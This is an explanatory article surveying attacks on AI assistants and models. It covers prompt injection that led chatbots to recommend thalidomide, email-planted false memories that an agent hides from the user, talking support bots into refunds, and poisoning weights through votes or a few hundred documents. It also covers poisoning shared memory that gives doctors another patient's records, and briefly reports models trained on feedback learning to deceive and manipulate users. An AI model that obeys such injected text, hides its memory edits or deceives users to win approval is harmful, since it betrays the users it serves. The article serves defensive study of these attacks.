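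In their scenario, a pregnant woman asks a chatbot about nausea. Code in her browser adds hidden instructions to the start of her first message, meant to make the model recommend thalidomide, a drug that causes severe birth defects. In October 2025, the researchers ran the conversation five times on each of three leading models. By the fourth turn, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had recommended thalidomide in all five runs, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet in four. No model recommended it without the injection. The conversations ended at the fourth turn, so the researchers didn't test whether the models would have kept recommending the drug.

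The study's best-known figures come from a larger experiment of 216 dialogues that did not use browser code. The researchers ran each of 12 medical scenarios six times on each of three models (GPT-4o-mini, Gemini-2.0-flash-lite and Claude-3-haiku), three times with an injection and three times without. Software added the injection to the patient's message at the third turn.

| Result | With injection | Share |
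|---|---|---|
| Unsafe recommendation at the fourth turn | 102 of 108 | 94.4% |
| Unsafe recommendation still present at the sixth turn | 75 of 108 | 69.4% |

The patient asked about safety between those two turns, so in most cases the models still gave the bad advice after a direct question about it. Claude-3-haiku was the most resistant, keeping to the advice in 14 of 36 dialogues. The injections may not explain all of this persistence. In the opioid scenarios, 18 of 36 injected dialogues still contained the recommendation at the sixth turn, but 10 of 36 dialogues without an injection also contained a milder form of it.

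All the patients were simulated, the larger experiment used small models that are now old, and the browser experiment had only 15 injected conversations, all about one drug. The browser attack also assumes a lot, because the attacker must be able to rewrite what the victim sends. An attacker with that access could probably rewrite the answer on her screen too, but the injection also makes the model defend the bad advice when she asks follow-up questions.

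Whether this counts as a single-user attack depends on how the code got into the user's browser. If the attacker installed it on her laptop, it does, because he chose her as the target. If it came with an extension that thousands of people downloaded, he didn't choose any particular user, and the injection reached users through the extension rather than through the model. That case doesn't fit any of the three classes well.

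A real flaw in Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser assistant, raises the same difficulty. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) lists it among four attacks on AI agents that researchers published within about ten days in July 2026. The firm Manifold Security found that another browser extension could fake a user's click and start one of nine built-in tasks, three of which read the user's Gmail, calendar or latest Google document.

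The Hacker News' *Researchers Say Claude for Chrome Flaw Lets Rogue Extensions Trigger Gmail Reads* (2026) explains that Anthropic had already stopped outside code from supplying its own prompts. The rogue extension can only choose from Anthropic's list, so the model is not obeying text the attacker wrote. This is therefore not strictly a prompt injection, but it could help with one. An attacker who has emailed the victim would no longer have to wait for her to ask about her mail, because the extension's fake click would start the task that reads it. She would still have to approve the task in the default mode, but not in the "Act without asking" mode. Anthropic had not released a patch by 14 July.

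Vedomosti's *Четыре исследования выявили возможности для взлома ИИ-моделей* (2026), a Russian summary of Constantin's article, describes the other three attacks. One plants a false memory through an email, and it counts as an attack on one user if the attacker chooses the recipient. Another uses fewer than ten malicious examples to make a model write insecure code, which changes the model for everyone who uses it. The last concerns connectors, the links between an assistant and outside services, which often gain new functions without the user's control. This is a permissions problem and involves no text aimed at a particular person.

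### Prompts that users paste themselves

An attacker without access to the victim's inbox or browser can try to get her to enter the malicious instruction herself. He might send her a "useful prompt" for planning a trip or checking a contract, with an extra instruction somewhere in the middle. If she pastes the prompt into her assistant, the instruction arrives as part of her own message, which gives it an authority that a poisoned email lacks.

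The attacker doesn't need to know which services the user has connected, but he does need to know what kind of prompt she would want. The attack fails if she reads the prompt carefully.

Microsoft's researchers list pasted prompts as one way to change what an assistant remembers. Help Net Security's *That “summarize with AI” button might be manipulating you* (2026) reports that the attacks in the trend they observed used links with the prompt already filled in, so the victim only had to click once. Over 60 days, the researchers collected 50 different prompts from 31 organisations in 14 industries. The prompts were meant to make assistants treat certain companies or websites as trusted sources.

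Most of this was advertising aimed at anyone who came across it. The typical example was a "Summarize with AI" button on a public website, although some links arrived by email. The figures count prompts and organisations, not victims, so they don't show how often the prompts work.

### Why a private memory outlasts the conversation

The calendar attacks ended with the conversation, unless the user asked about her calendar again and the invitation was still there. An injection that gets into an assistant's memory lasts longer because the application itself reloads it.

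Suppose user A has a private memory *M*ₐ. In each new conversation, the model receives

*C* = ⟨*s*, *u*, *d* ∪ *M*ₐ⟩

where *s*, *u* and *d* are the system prompt, her message and the outside data, as before. If the attacker gets a false note into *M*ₐ, it can appear in every later *C* that belongs to her, even after she deletes the original email. User B's conversations load *M*ᵦ, which does not contain the note. The attack's persistence has increased, while its reach is still one person. If A and B shared a memory, B's assistant would read the note as well.

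MemGhost, a tool that researchers described in July 2026, carries out this attack with one email. It is probably the memory attack in Constantin's article, since the description and month match. According to The Hacker News' *New MemGhost Attack Plants Persistent False Memories in AI Agents* (2026), the main target was OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent that keeps its notes in text files and loads the most important ones at the start of each session.

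In the attack, the agent reads the email, writes a false note into one of those files, and doesn't mention the note in its reply. In a later session, the note changes the agent's answer or action. One test note stated that the user's daily limit on the payment service Zelle had risen to $10,000.

The researchers counted an attack as successful only if all three steps worked. In 56 test cases with the agent running in the background, MemGhost succeeded 87.5 per cent of the time against OpenClaw on GPT-5.4 and 71.4 per cent against an agent built with Anthropic's Claude Code tools on Sonnet 4.6. Success was generally lower when the user could see the agent's reply. Every test began with the email already in the inbox, so the figures don't account for emails that a spam filter would have stopped.

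A planted note can also stay inactive until it is useful to the attacker. *Trojan Hippo* (Das, Piet and colleagues, 2026) studies notes that take effect only when the user discusses a sensitive subject, such as her finances, and then make the model send her data to the attacker. The attacker therefore doesn't have to guess when she will bring it up.

The user can often find and remove such a note. Embrace The Red's *Hacking Gemini's Memory with Prompt Injection and Delayed Tool Invocation* describes an attack on Gemini's memory through a document and points to a page where users can see everything Gemini has saved about them. But they have to think to check it. Agents like OpenClaw don't show their file edits in the chat, and few people open the files.

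The harm can also spread beyond the clerk, even if no colleague's assistant reads the false note. If the note leads her assistant to pay the wrong supplier, her employer loses the money.

### What the attacker gains by choosing

Choosing a specific victim lets the attacker tailor the message to her. A lie about a Zelle limit is useless against someone who doesn't use Zelle, and an instruction to open the windows works only in a home with motorised windows connected to Google Home. A colleague or former friend may already know these things, while a stranger has to find them out for each new victim. The victim's calendar settings may also treat a colleague or former friend as a known sender.

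Nassi and colleagues nevertheless describe the extra effort of attacking more people as negligible, because the attacker only has to send the same invitation to more addresses. This is true of an injection that would work on anyone, such as one that sends the day's meetings to an outside server. It is less true of the burglar, who also has to know where the victim lives and be there when the windows open. EchoLeak suggests that researching the victim matters more at some stages than at others. Such research was a poor way to get the email retrieved, but knowing what the victim works on would help an attacker decide whose data was worth stealing.

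Tailoring may also help an attacker get past a strong model, though the evidence is thin. *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant* (Willison, 2026) describes a challenge in which Fernando Irarrázaval invited the public to email his OpenClaw assistant and extract a secret. The assistant ran on Claude Opus 4.6, with explicit rules against revealing credentials or obeying commands in emails. None of the 6,000 attempts succeeded.

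In his own account, *What happens when you put an AI agent's email on Hacker News*, Irarrázaval notes that most people tried a single message. The assistant also did not answer every email, so attackers learned little from their failures. He thinks someone who exchanged 20 emails with the assistant and built rapport would be more dangerous than someone who sent 20 variations at once. He did not test this, and such an attacker would have to spend far more time on each victim.

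MemGhost's much higher success rates do not contradict his result, because it attacked different models and aimed to save a false note rather than reveal a secret. Its creators also did their experimenting in advance, by training an email-writing model against a copy of a personal agent. The finished tool writes each email in one go, without any exchange with the victim. The attacker still has to choose a victim and a lie worth planting, but no longer has to work out the wording for each person.

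## How is an attack on the model itself set up?

An attacker who targets the model can open the chat window and start typing like any other user. He doesn't need to choose a victim, find her inbox or guess what she will ask. His next step depends on whether he is targeting the assistant he is chatting with or the underlying model.

A model-level attack can target either the assistant or the model's weights, and the two need very different preparation. An attacker who targets the assistant tries to make it break its operator's rules in his own conversation, for example by talking an airline's support bot into a refund he isn't owed. The operator bears the loss, and the assistant stays the same for the next customer. Other attackers try to change the weights, the billions of numbers adjusted in training that determine how the model responds to any input. If the attack succeeds, everyone who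 uses the model gets the altered behaviour, even though their own conversations contain nothing the attacker wrote.

### Breaking the operator's rules in one conversation

Attacking an assistant directly takes little effort because the attacker sees each reply at once and can change his wording and try again. An attacker who emails a clerk can't do this. The same text may also work on the third attempt after failing twice.

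The attacker usually wants either information about the assistant or a concession from it. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) cites two leaks from 2023, one of Bing Chat's system prompt, including its codename, Sydney, and one of the system prompt for Snapchat's chatbot, My AI. According to the same paper, the firm Swept AI has found working agents that disclose which tools they can call, with full documentation, and will demonstrate a call after a single prompt. An attacker can use such a list to plan the next attempt. Some system prompts also contain credentials.

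In an early measurement of these attacks in 2022, Perez and Ribeiro took 35 application prompts from OpenAI's examples page, added short handwritten attacks and ran them on several versions of GPT-3. On text-davinci-002, goal hijacking made the model print the attacker's phrase in 58.6 per cent of attempts. Prompt leaking succeeded much less often, though sources differ on the rate. *Survey of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models Revealed by Adversarial Attacks* (2023) gives 28.6 per cent, while a summary of Perez and Ribeiro's paper on the AE Studio website gives 23.6 per cent.

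Small changes to the text had a large effect on the hijacking rate. Putting a ten-character separator before the attack raised it from 43.6 to 58.6 per cent. A harmless target phrase worked 70 per cent of the time, compared with 49.3 per cent for "Kill all humans". Older and weaker versions of GPT-3 were hijacked less often, between 13.8 and 30.5 per cent of the time. The *Survey* suggests this was because they were worse at following instructions of any kind.

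*Goal Hijacking Attack on Large Language Models via Pseudo-Conversation Injection* (2024) describes a subtler method that adds an invented exchange after the user's question, so that the model treats the question as answered and moves on to the attacker's instruction. The method outperformed older ones on GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Qwen 2.5. It probably exploits models' reliance on the style of a text, which Ye and colleagues later measured.

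### Talking a support bot into a refund

Zhang (2025), in *Language Model Agents Under Attack*, tested whether customers could persuade support bots to give them something worth money. The benchmark has 100 attack scripts across ten services, including an airline, a hotel front desk, a bank and a healthcare portal. In each test, the model received instructions for the service and then one message from a customer who wanted something the rules did not allow. The model had no tools or web access, and Zhang recorded only its first reply. Two models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, scored each reply from 0 to 5, and Zhang counted a score of 4 or 5 as a successful attack.

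Some services are easier to exploit than others, and one judge may be stricter than the other. Zhang therefore fitted a logistic regression, which has roughly this form:

logit Pr(success) = β₀ + γ(service) + δ(model) + η(judge)

To get the adjusted rate for one model, Zhang used the regression to predict the result of every test as if that model had taken it, leaving the service and judge unchanged, and averaged the predictions.

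| Model | Adjusted success rate of the attacks | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 26.5% | 20.9–31.7% |
| GPT-5 | 22.5% | 16.1–26.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14.0% | 10.2–19.0% |
| GPT-4o | 8.5% | 5.7–12.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 6.5% | 3.9–10.7% |

Attack success depended more on the service than on the model. Attacks succeeded about 56 per cent of the time against the airline bot, about 28 per cent against the hotel bot, and only 2 to 6 per cent against the housing, healthcare and second-hand marketplace bots. The most effective technique, with a 26.2 per cent success rate, was to split a request into innocent-looking parts and have the model put them together. The least effective family of techniques, at 10.2 per cent, is harder to interpret because the paper describes it as explicit attempts to override instructions in one place and as prompt leakage in another.

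Attacks succeeded against GPT-5 more than twice as often as against the older GPT-4o. Similarly, the stronger versions of GPT-3 had been easier to hijack. But capability alone doesn't explain the ranking, because Claude Opus 4.1 was also a strong model in 2025 and attacks succeeded against it least often. The drop from 58.6 per cent in 2022 isn't evidence of progress, because printing a phrase and granting a refund are different tasks.

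Zhang's figures measure how readily a model agrees to a concession. No bot in the study paid anything out, and a company that requires human approval for refunds would stop some of the attacks counted as successes. But a real customer can keep arguing after the first reply. The 100 scripts were spread over ten services, so the airline result is based on only about ten scripts and may reflect their wording more than anything about airlines. The two judges were also among the models tested, although they ranked the techniques in the same order.

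Zhang points out that repeated concessions can shift costs onto others, so honest customers may eventually pay for the refunds. Those customers' conversations with the bot stay the same. If the attacker posts a script that works, other people can use it, but each has to type it in.

### Why a prompt cannot change the weights

A model with weights *θ* draws its response *R* from a probability distribution

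π( *R* | *C* ; *θ* )

where *C* is the context, as before. A user's message changes *C*. It leaves *θ* alone, because a deployed model uses its weights to generate text without altering them. When the conversation ends, the next user starts with a new *C* and the same *θ*. (Shared memories and document indexes can carry an attacker's text into other people's contexts, but they don't change *θ* either.)

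The weights change only when someone trains the model further. Training software runs the model on a dataset, uses a formula called a loss function to measure how far the model is from the desired behaviour, and adjusts the weights, *θ*, to reduce the loss. The attacker therefore has to get something into that dataset, which could be text he wrote or his judgement of text the model wrote.

Chat services collect such verdicts through the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under each answer, and some providers periodically use them to update their models. Training on this feedback can produce harmful behavior even without an attacker. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* describes experiments where models trained on feedback from simulated users reliably learned to manipulate and deceive users to win approval.

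### Teaching a model a falsehood by voting

In *LLM Hypnosis* (2025), Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues asked whether a user with only a chat window and those two buttons could teach a model something false. Other attacks on feedback data usually assume more access. In *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026), for example, the attacker can reverse the preference labels in the provider's dataset. The attacker in *LLM Hypnosis* chooses the prompt and the vote, but the model writes the answer.

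That seems to rule out teaching the model anything new. Suppose the attacker wants the model to say that a wag is an African jungle animal. If he asks what a wag is, the model will normally answer that it has no information about such an animal, so he doesn't get the answer he wants to vote for. If he tells the model to describe the wag as an African jungle animal, it may comply every time, but then a vote can hardly make that answer more likely.

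The researchers have the model toss an imaginary coin and give a true or a false statement depending on the result. The attacker votes for the false statement whenever the model gives it.

A simplified case shows why he wants even odds. Suppose the model has only two possible answers and gives the false one with probability *p* = σ(*a*), where σ is the logistic function and *a* is a number that training can raise or lower. The attacker sees the false answer in a share *p* of his attempts. Each upvote then pushes *a* up in proportion to 1 − *p*, which is the slope of log *p*. The expected push per attempt is therefore proportional to

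*p* (1 − *p*)

This is zero if the false answer is impossible or certain, and largest at *p* = ½. Voting against the true answer whenever it appears adds the same amount again.

GPT-5 produced the false statement 43 per cent of the time over five trials of 30 attempts. Qwen 2.5-7B produced it 47 per cent of the time, and Zephyr-7B, the model used in the main experiments, 68 per cent.

But ordinary users don't ask for coin tosses, so the attack works only if training on the attacker's odd prompt also changes the model's answer to a plain question. In a second version, he adds the plain question to the end of his prompt. The training then rewards the false answer in a context that includes the question, which should make the model more likely to give that answer when someone asks the question alone.

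### How votes become weights

The effect of a vote on the weights depends on the loss function. The main experiments used KTO (Kahneman-Tversky Optimization), which can learn from single votes:

L(KTO) = E[ 1 − σ( *f* β ( *r*(*x*, *y*) − *z*₀(*x*) ) ) ]

*r*(*x*, *y*) = log( π(*y* | *x* ; *θ*) / π(*y* | *x* ; *θ*ref) )

Here *x* is the prompt, *y* is the answer, and *f* is +1 for an upvote and −1 for a downvote. *r* measures how much more likely the answer is now than under a reference copy of the model, and *z*₀ measures how far the model's answers to *x* have drifted from that copy. The constant β sets how sensitive the loss is to these differences. Training reduces the loss by making upvoted answers more likely and downvoted answers less likely. The formula has no term for whether an answer is true or whether the user had a good reason for his prompt.

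DPO (Direct Preference Optimization) learns from pairs of answers to the same prompt, one preferred (*y*⁺) and one rejected (*y*⁻):

L(DPO) = −E[ log σ( β ( *r*(*x*, *y*⁺) − *r*(*x*, *y*⁻) ) ) ]

It widens the gap between the two, so an attacker who prefers the false answer pushes the model in the same direction as under KTO.

Hillel and colleagues' standard run had 2,000 training examples. The attacker supplied 10 per cent of them, or 200, and the rest came from UltraFeedback, a public dataset that stood in for ordinary users' feedback. The researchers first gave the attacker privileged access, meaning that he could put the false answers straight into the training data. They then took that access away. These are the results under KTO:

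| Attacker's access | Test | How often the model gave the attacker's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Privileged | Choice between two answers | 97% |
| Privileged | Open question | 93% |
| Coin toss and votes | Choice, invented animals | 51%, up from 5% |
| Coin toss with the plain question added, and votes | Choice, invented animals | 65%, up from 5% |
| Prompts and votes | Choice, false financial news | 80.7%, up from 34% |
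| Prompts and votes | Choice, insecure code | 53% |
| Prompts and votes | Open coding task, insecure code | 60% |
| Prompts and votes | Open question, invented animals or false news | Original answers in runs of up to 5,000 examples; 16% in a preliminary run of 10,000 |

The results with privileged access show that this kind of training can change what a model states as fact, not just its tone, but they are an upper bound on what a voting user could achieve. When the user had no privileged access, the trained model chose the false statement about wags half to two-thirds of the time. Guessing would pick it half the time, but the original model had chosen it only 5 per cent of the time, so the votes had an effect.

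The open questions are the better test, because people rarely ask a chatbot to choose between two statements about wags. On these questions, the attack on facts mostly failed. The researchers tried datasets of 1,000, 2,000 and 5,000 examples with 10, 30 or 40 per cent of them poisoned, and the model went back to its original answers. False content appeared only in a preliminary run of 10,000 examples, half of them the attacker's, and in only 16 per cent of the answers. The paper's introduction suggests a much stronger effect, in which a small number of interactions is enough to make the model assert falsehoods about wags in very different contexts.

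Insecure code was the exception. The researchers rewarded code that skips the check on a website's security certificate, which leaves the connection open to interception. With only the standard 200 poisoned examples, the trained model wrote this flaw into 60 per cent of its solutions to open coding tasks. Hillel and colleagues think it is easier to shift a model towards behaviour it already knows than to make it contradict its earlier knowledge. If so, the attack is a bigger danger to people who ask for code than to people who ask about animals, particularly since the flawed program still works.

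The effects were small under DPO. The poisoned choice appeared in 11 per cent of cases relative to the original model, and poisoned content appeared in 5 per cent of open answers. The paper calls this comparable to KTO, but the figure for KTO was 51 to 65 per cent in the same multiple-choice setting. The results show that the weakness isn't unique to KTO, and they suggest that the choice of training method matters a great deal.

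The attack barely affected the model's general ability. The model's score on TinyMMLU, a short test covering many academic subjects, fell from 63.2 to 62.9 per cent after the privileged attack and stayed around 60 per cent after the attack by votes. A provider that checked only such a benchmark would have no reason to suspect an attack.

### Would it work on a real service?

Nobody has shown that the attack would work on the leading commercial models. Hillel and colleagues trained far smaller models, with 7 billion parameters (weights). They tested only the coin toss on GPT-5, because they could not train it on the resulting votes. A larger model might resist the false lesson better, or might learn it from fewer examples.

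The feedback was also simulated. A script built the dataset from prepared statements and assigned the votes, so no attacker had to get past a provider's account limits or filters. Someone who submitted hundreds of coin tosses about the same animal would presumably be easy to spot. The researchers acknowledge that commercial systems may have safeguards they could not evaluate, and they contacted major providers about the problem.

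The 10 per cent share is also an assumption, and one user of a popular service would supply far less than a tenth of its feedback. But in the false-news experiment, 100 poisoned examples among 10,000 ordinary ones produced a success rate of 73 per cent. Hillel and colleagues suggest that this is because the attacker's votes all push the model in one direction, while ordinary votes on unrelated subjects do little to cancel them. That experiment used multiple-choice questions. The 34 per cent baseline also shows that the model was already prone to accept false financial news.

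A group could cast more feedback votes than one person. *Unvalidated Trust* (2025) describes a simulated campaign that rewards answers giving 1777 as the year of the United States' founding, until the model begins to prefer it to 1776. The paper adds that a real system's vulnerability depends on how exposed its feedback channel is, how large and long the campaign is, and whether the provider looks for unusual patterns. Providers rarely publish enough about these factors for outsiders to judge how vulnerable a system is.

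### Hidden instructions learned in training

An attacker who can contribute whole training examples doesn't need to rely on votes. Yan, Yadav and colleagues (2023), in *Backdooring Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models with Virtual Prompt Injection*, used such examples to make a model act as if a hidden instruction followed every question on a chosen topic. If *X* is the set of questions on the topic and *p* is the hidden instruction, or virtual prompt, the poisoned model *M* should behave like this:

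*M*(*x*) = response to *x* ⊕ *p*, if *x* is in *X*

*M*(*x*) = response to *x*, otherwise

The sign ⊕ means the instruction is added to the question. For example, *X* might be all questions about Joe Biden, and *p* an instruction to describe him negatively. A user who asks for an analysis of his healthcare plan then gets a negative one, although nobody typed that instruction into the conversation.

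To build the poisoned data, the researchers had ChatGPT write many questions on the topic. They gave each question to another model together with the virtual prompt, then saved the question and the slanted answer without the virtual prompt. A model trained on these pairs learns the slant without being given the instruction.

Yan and colleagues mixed the pairs into the 52,000 examples used to train Alpaca, an early open model. With 52 poisoned examples, the share of negative answers to questions about Biden rose from 0 to 40 per cent. With half as many, it rose to 26 per cent, and with ten times as many, only to 44.5 per cent. Some questions, such as which president Biden served under, leave no room for a negative answer.

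Training with 520 poisoned examples raised the share of negative answers about OpenAI from 6 to 72 per cent, but the share about abortion rose only from 10 to 32 per cent. The researchers suspect that a model is harder to shift on a subject that its earlier training covered heavily. In a separate test, they trained the model to insert a harmless line of code into Python programs. The line appeared in 39.6 per cent of its Python answers and only 3 per cent of its Java answers, which suggests that the effect was mostly limited to the chosen topic.

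Training Alpaca to follow the negative instruction worked better than typing it into the prompt. When the researchers added the instruction to questions for an unpoisoned Alpaca, only 11 per cent of its answers about Biden were negative. Alpaca was poor at following instructions, so a current model would probably follow a typed instruction more often.

The attacker needs access to the tuning data, which Yan and colleagues admit is a significant obstacle. He might publish a useful-looking dataset and hope that a developer adopts it, or work for a firm that writes training examples. The developer could also be the attacker. A company that wanted to slant its own model might prefer to alter the tuning data rather than add a line to the system prompt, which a user could leak.

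### The number of poisoned documents

Those 52 examples were 0.1 per cent of Alpaca's tuning data. The same share of the text used in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, would be far more than most attackers could place. If an attacker needed a fixed share, larger models would be safer because developers train them on more text.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that an attacker needs a roughly fixed number of poisoned documents. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then random gibberish. The aim was to create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the trigger is present, which in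 this case was writing gibberish.

With 100 documents the attack failed. With 250 it worked on models of every size, even though the largest had read more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so their share of the largest model's training text was

(250 × 1,680) / 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.00016%

compared with 0.0035 per cent for the smallest model. One possible reason is that larger models learn more from each example, which may offset the extra clean text.

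The pattern also held for other behaviours and later stages of training. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (trained it further on a smaller dataset) to comply with harmful requests that included a trigger. Raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples hardly changed the success rate. They found the same with GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they fine-tuned through OpenAI's public service.

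Placing 250 documents on the public web is much easier than controlling a fixed share of it, but the provider must still collect them and keep them after filtering. Souly and colleagues also found that further training on clean text slowly weakened one of their backdoors. They did not test whether a backdoor planted in pretraining would survive the training that later turns a raw model into an assistant, so they have not demonstrated a complete attack on a finished product.

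Who is harmed also depends on the trigger. Ordinary users will almost never type an obscure phrase, so a backdoor triggered by gibberish may sit in a model that millions of people use without affecting any of them. Yan and colleagues used a topic as the trigger, so anyone who asked about Biden could set it off.

Hillel and colleagues cite this work as a reason to take their own attack more seriously, since it implies that a large amount of honest feedback would not necessarily outweigh an attacker's votes. The results of their false-news experiment are consistent with this, but the results from their open questions are less clear. The only run that changed the model's answers about facts had both the most poisoned examples and the largest poisoned share, so we can't tell whether the number or the share mattered.

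### Prompt injection or data poisoning?

Researchers disagree about what to call attacks that change a model's weights. Willison defines prompt injection as a vulnerability that arises when an application joins a trusted prompt to untrusted input. That definition would exclude all attacks on the weights, because the victim's input contains nothing from the attacker. Souly and colleagues use the term "data poisoning" for their attack.

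Yan and colleagues use "injection" in the name of their attack but classify it as a backdoor attack, and say "targeted poisoning" would be the stricter term. They distinguish it from direct and indirect injection because the attacker never manipulates the model's input. Rossi and colleagues nevertheless count it as indirect injection, and stress that the model behaves as if someone had given it an extra instruction.

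Hillel and colleagues distinguish *LLM Hypnosis* from both prompt hacks and training-data poisoning, though they also call it "feedback poisoning". Derner and colleagues had already used "data poisoning" for the similar attack of feeding a chatbot misleading conversations.

If a prompt injection is attacker-written text that a model treats as an instruction, Yan's and Souly's attacks are data poisoning. The models learn from the poisoned examples without obeying them, and the virtual prompt appears neither in the training data nor in the user's question. *LLM Hypnosis* is closer to prompt injection because the model obeys the attacker's request for a coin toss. But the request is harmless in itself, and few operators would object to it. The harm comes when the provider trains on the votes, so this attack is also better described as data poisoning that uses a prompt.

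The label doesn't change the classification by target, because all users share the model's weights, however the attacker reaches them. But it does tell an investigator where to look. The evidence would be in the votes or the training data, which the provider holds, and a search of the victims' conversations for malicious text would find nothing.

An operator who rents the model can't do much from the outside either. Yan and colleagues added to each question an instruction to be accurate and unbiased, and it had almost no effect on the slant in Alpaca's answers. On a poisoned GPT-3.5 Turbo, the same instruction cut negative answers about Biden from 29 to 12 per cent, still far above the clean model's 0.5 per cent.

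## How does an injection in shared memory or documents reach other users?

Many applications build each user's context partly from material shared with other users. Anyone who alters that material alters what the model reads in other people's conversations, so the assistant's behaviour towards everyone can change while its weights stay the same.

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *No Attacker Needed*, describe such an assistant as a shared store with two operations. The application writes to the store after each exchange and reads from it before each answer. In simplified form, suppose user A sends the message *u*ₐ and gets the response *R*ₐ, and user B later asks *u*ᵦ:

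*M*′ = Write( *M*, *u*ₐ, *R*ₐ )

*C*ᵦ = ⟨ *s*, *u*ᵦ, *d* ∪ Read( *M*′, *u*ᵦ ) ⟩

Here *M* is the shared store and *C*ᵦ is the context that the model receives for B. A's message can affect B's answer even though A never contacts B.

### One entry's path from an attacker to a doctor

*Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) introduces MINJA, an attack on shared memory. One target is an agent that answers questions about patients' records by writing database code. It saves each question with its reasoning and code, then uses the saved entries as worked examples for later questions. The attacker is an ordinary user who cannot edit the memory directly. He might want anyone who asks about patient 1 to get patient 2's records.

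The attacker asks a normal question about patient 1 and claims in an added note that this patient's data has moved to patient 2's number. The model repeats the claim in its reasoning and looks up patient 2. The application saves the exchange.

The note makes the saved question look unusual, so a search for an ordinary question might not find it. The attacker therefore repeats the question several times, leaving out more of the note each time. The model has its earlier answers as examples, so it keeps reasoning the same way. By the end, the memory contains an ordinary question about patient 1, followed by reasoning that leads to patient 2.

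Later, a doctor asks what patient 1 has been prescribed. The application searches the memory for the questions most similar to hers and adds four entries to the model's context, including some of the attacker's. The model copies the reasoning in the attacker's entries and gives her patient 2's prescriptions. Her message was normal, and she has no reason to suspect that a stranger's question affected the answer.

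The attacker chose patient 1 but not the doctor or anyone else who might ask. This is a model-level attack because the entry is in shared state.

### Document indexes, system prompts and caches

A shared document index exposes users in much the same way, as in the earlier example of the supplier's false bank details. This attack is easier than MINJA because the attacker writes the passage himself and doesn't have to get the model to produce it.

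An attacker may need to poison only a tiny share of the index. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026) cites an attack called AgentPoison that succeeded more than 80 per cent of the time with less than 0.1 per cent of the corpus poisoned. But AgentPoison requires direct write access to the store and works only when a question contains a trigger phrase.

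The application puts the system prompt *s* at the start of every context, so one changed sentence would reach every user, whatever they asked, without depending on a search. The attacker would first have to get into the operator's configuration, for instance with a stolen password, so this route is more like an ordinary break-in. In *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026) cite research on this attack, known as system prompt poisoning, as an example of one that persists beyond a single user's injection.

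Some applications also save money by caching answers. When a new question closely resembles an old one, the application returns the old answer without running the model. If an attacker gets a bad answer into the cache, later users receive it word for word, and the model cannot reject it. The difficulty for the attacker, as in MINJA, is that the question has to resemble the ones other people will ask.

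Other caches store a model's internal state after it reads a text, so it doesn't have to read the text again. Lin and colleagues describe a study in which reusing this state sometimes led to different decisions from reading the same visible text from scratch. The cached state carried over information from the context in which the system created it. An operator who inspected only the text could therefore miss the cause of a bad answer.

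### Does MINJA work in a realistic memory?

MINJA's best-known result, an injection success rate of 98.2 per cent, covers only the attacker's own conversations. It is the share of his questions for which the agents produced the reasoning he wanted. When the researchers then asked the victims' questions, the agents followed the malicious reasoning 76.8 per cent of the time on average.

| Agent's task | Model | Injection success | Attack success |
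|---|---|---|---|
| Patient records (MIMIC-III) | GPT-4 | 95.6% | 57.0% |
| Medication records (eICU) | GPT-4 | 98.5% | 90.0% |
| Online shopping | GPT-4 | 96.3% | 77.4% |
| Online shopping | GPT-4o | 99.3% | 98.9% |
| Multiple-choice questions | GPT-4 | 100% | 68.9% |
| Multiple-choice questions | GPT-4o | 100% | 68.9% |

For each row, Dong and colleagues tried nine pairs of terms, each with a victim term and its replacement, such as two patients or two products. They mixed 10 or 15 attack questions with 30 or 50 ordinary ones, then tested the agents on questions that contained the victim term. The agents' performance on unrelated questions fell by less than 2 percentage points on average, except in the multiple-choice tests, where it fell by 10. Users would therefore see little general decline that could alert them to the attack.

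The memories started empty or with only four entries, whereas a working assistant might have thousands. With more entries, the attacker's may be less likely to be among the few placed in the victim's context. Dong and colleagues tested this by raising the number of ordinary questions from 25 to 100. Attack success fell from 68.9 to 31.1 per cent on MIMIC-III, but only from 95.6 to 88.9 per cent on the medication records, and it barely changed in the shopping tests. The researchers suggest that questions in MIMIC-III are short and similar from patient to patient, so an ordinary entry about someone else can displace the attacker's.

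Sunil and colleagues found a much sharper drop. With an empty memory, their version of the attack succeeded 62 per cent of the time on GPT-4o-mini. After they added six legitimate entries, two of them about the victim, it succeeded less than 7 per cent of the time. On Llama-3.1-8B, the success rate fell from 53 per cent to zero. When the agent retrieved ten entries for each question instead of three, the success rate rose again, to 38 per cent on GPT-4o-mini and 27 per cent on Llama.

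These results come from one pair of patients and two small models, and the attacker made only two to four attempts, compared with 15 in Dong and colleagues' patient tests. The search method also differed. Sunil and colleagues' agent ranked entries by edit distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn one text into another, so an entry that still contained part of the attacker's note matched a plain question poorly. Dong and colleagues mainly compared embeddings (vectors that represent meaning), as in the EchoLeak attack.

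Sunil and colleagues conclude that the attack would be very hard in a hospital system with millions of records. That seems too strong, because an entry competes mainly with other entries that resemble the victim's question. A million unrelated notes would do little to protect a patient whom few people have asked about.

*MemoryDojo* (2026) tested poisoning attacks on several newer memory systems after filling them with ordinary conversation histories. The attacks still worked, but poisoned entries reached later answers less often than in memories without that history. The drop was largest for a system called Letta. Four systems still stored more than 95 per cent of the attacker's entries, while a fifth, Mem0, stored fewer than half. The poisoning also made three of the systems worse at recalling legitimate conversations.

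### Getting past a memory that rewrites what it stores

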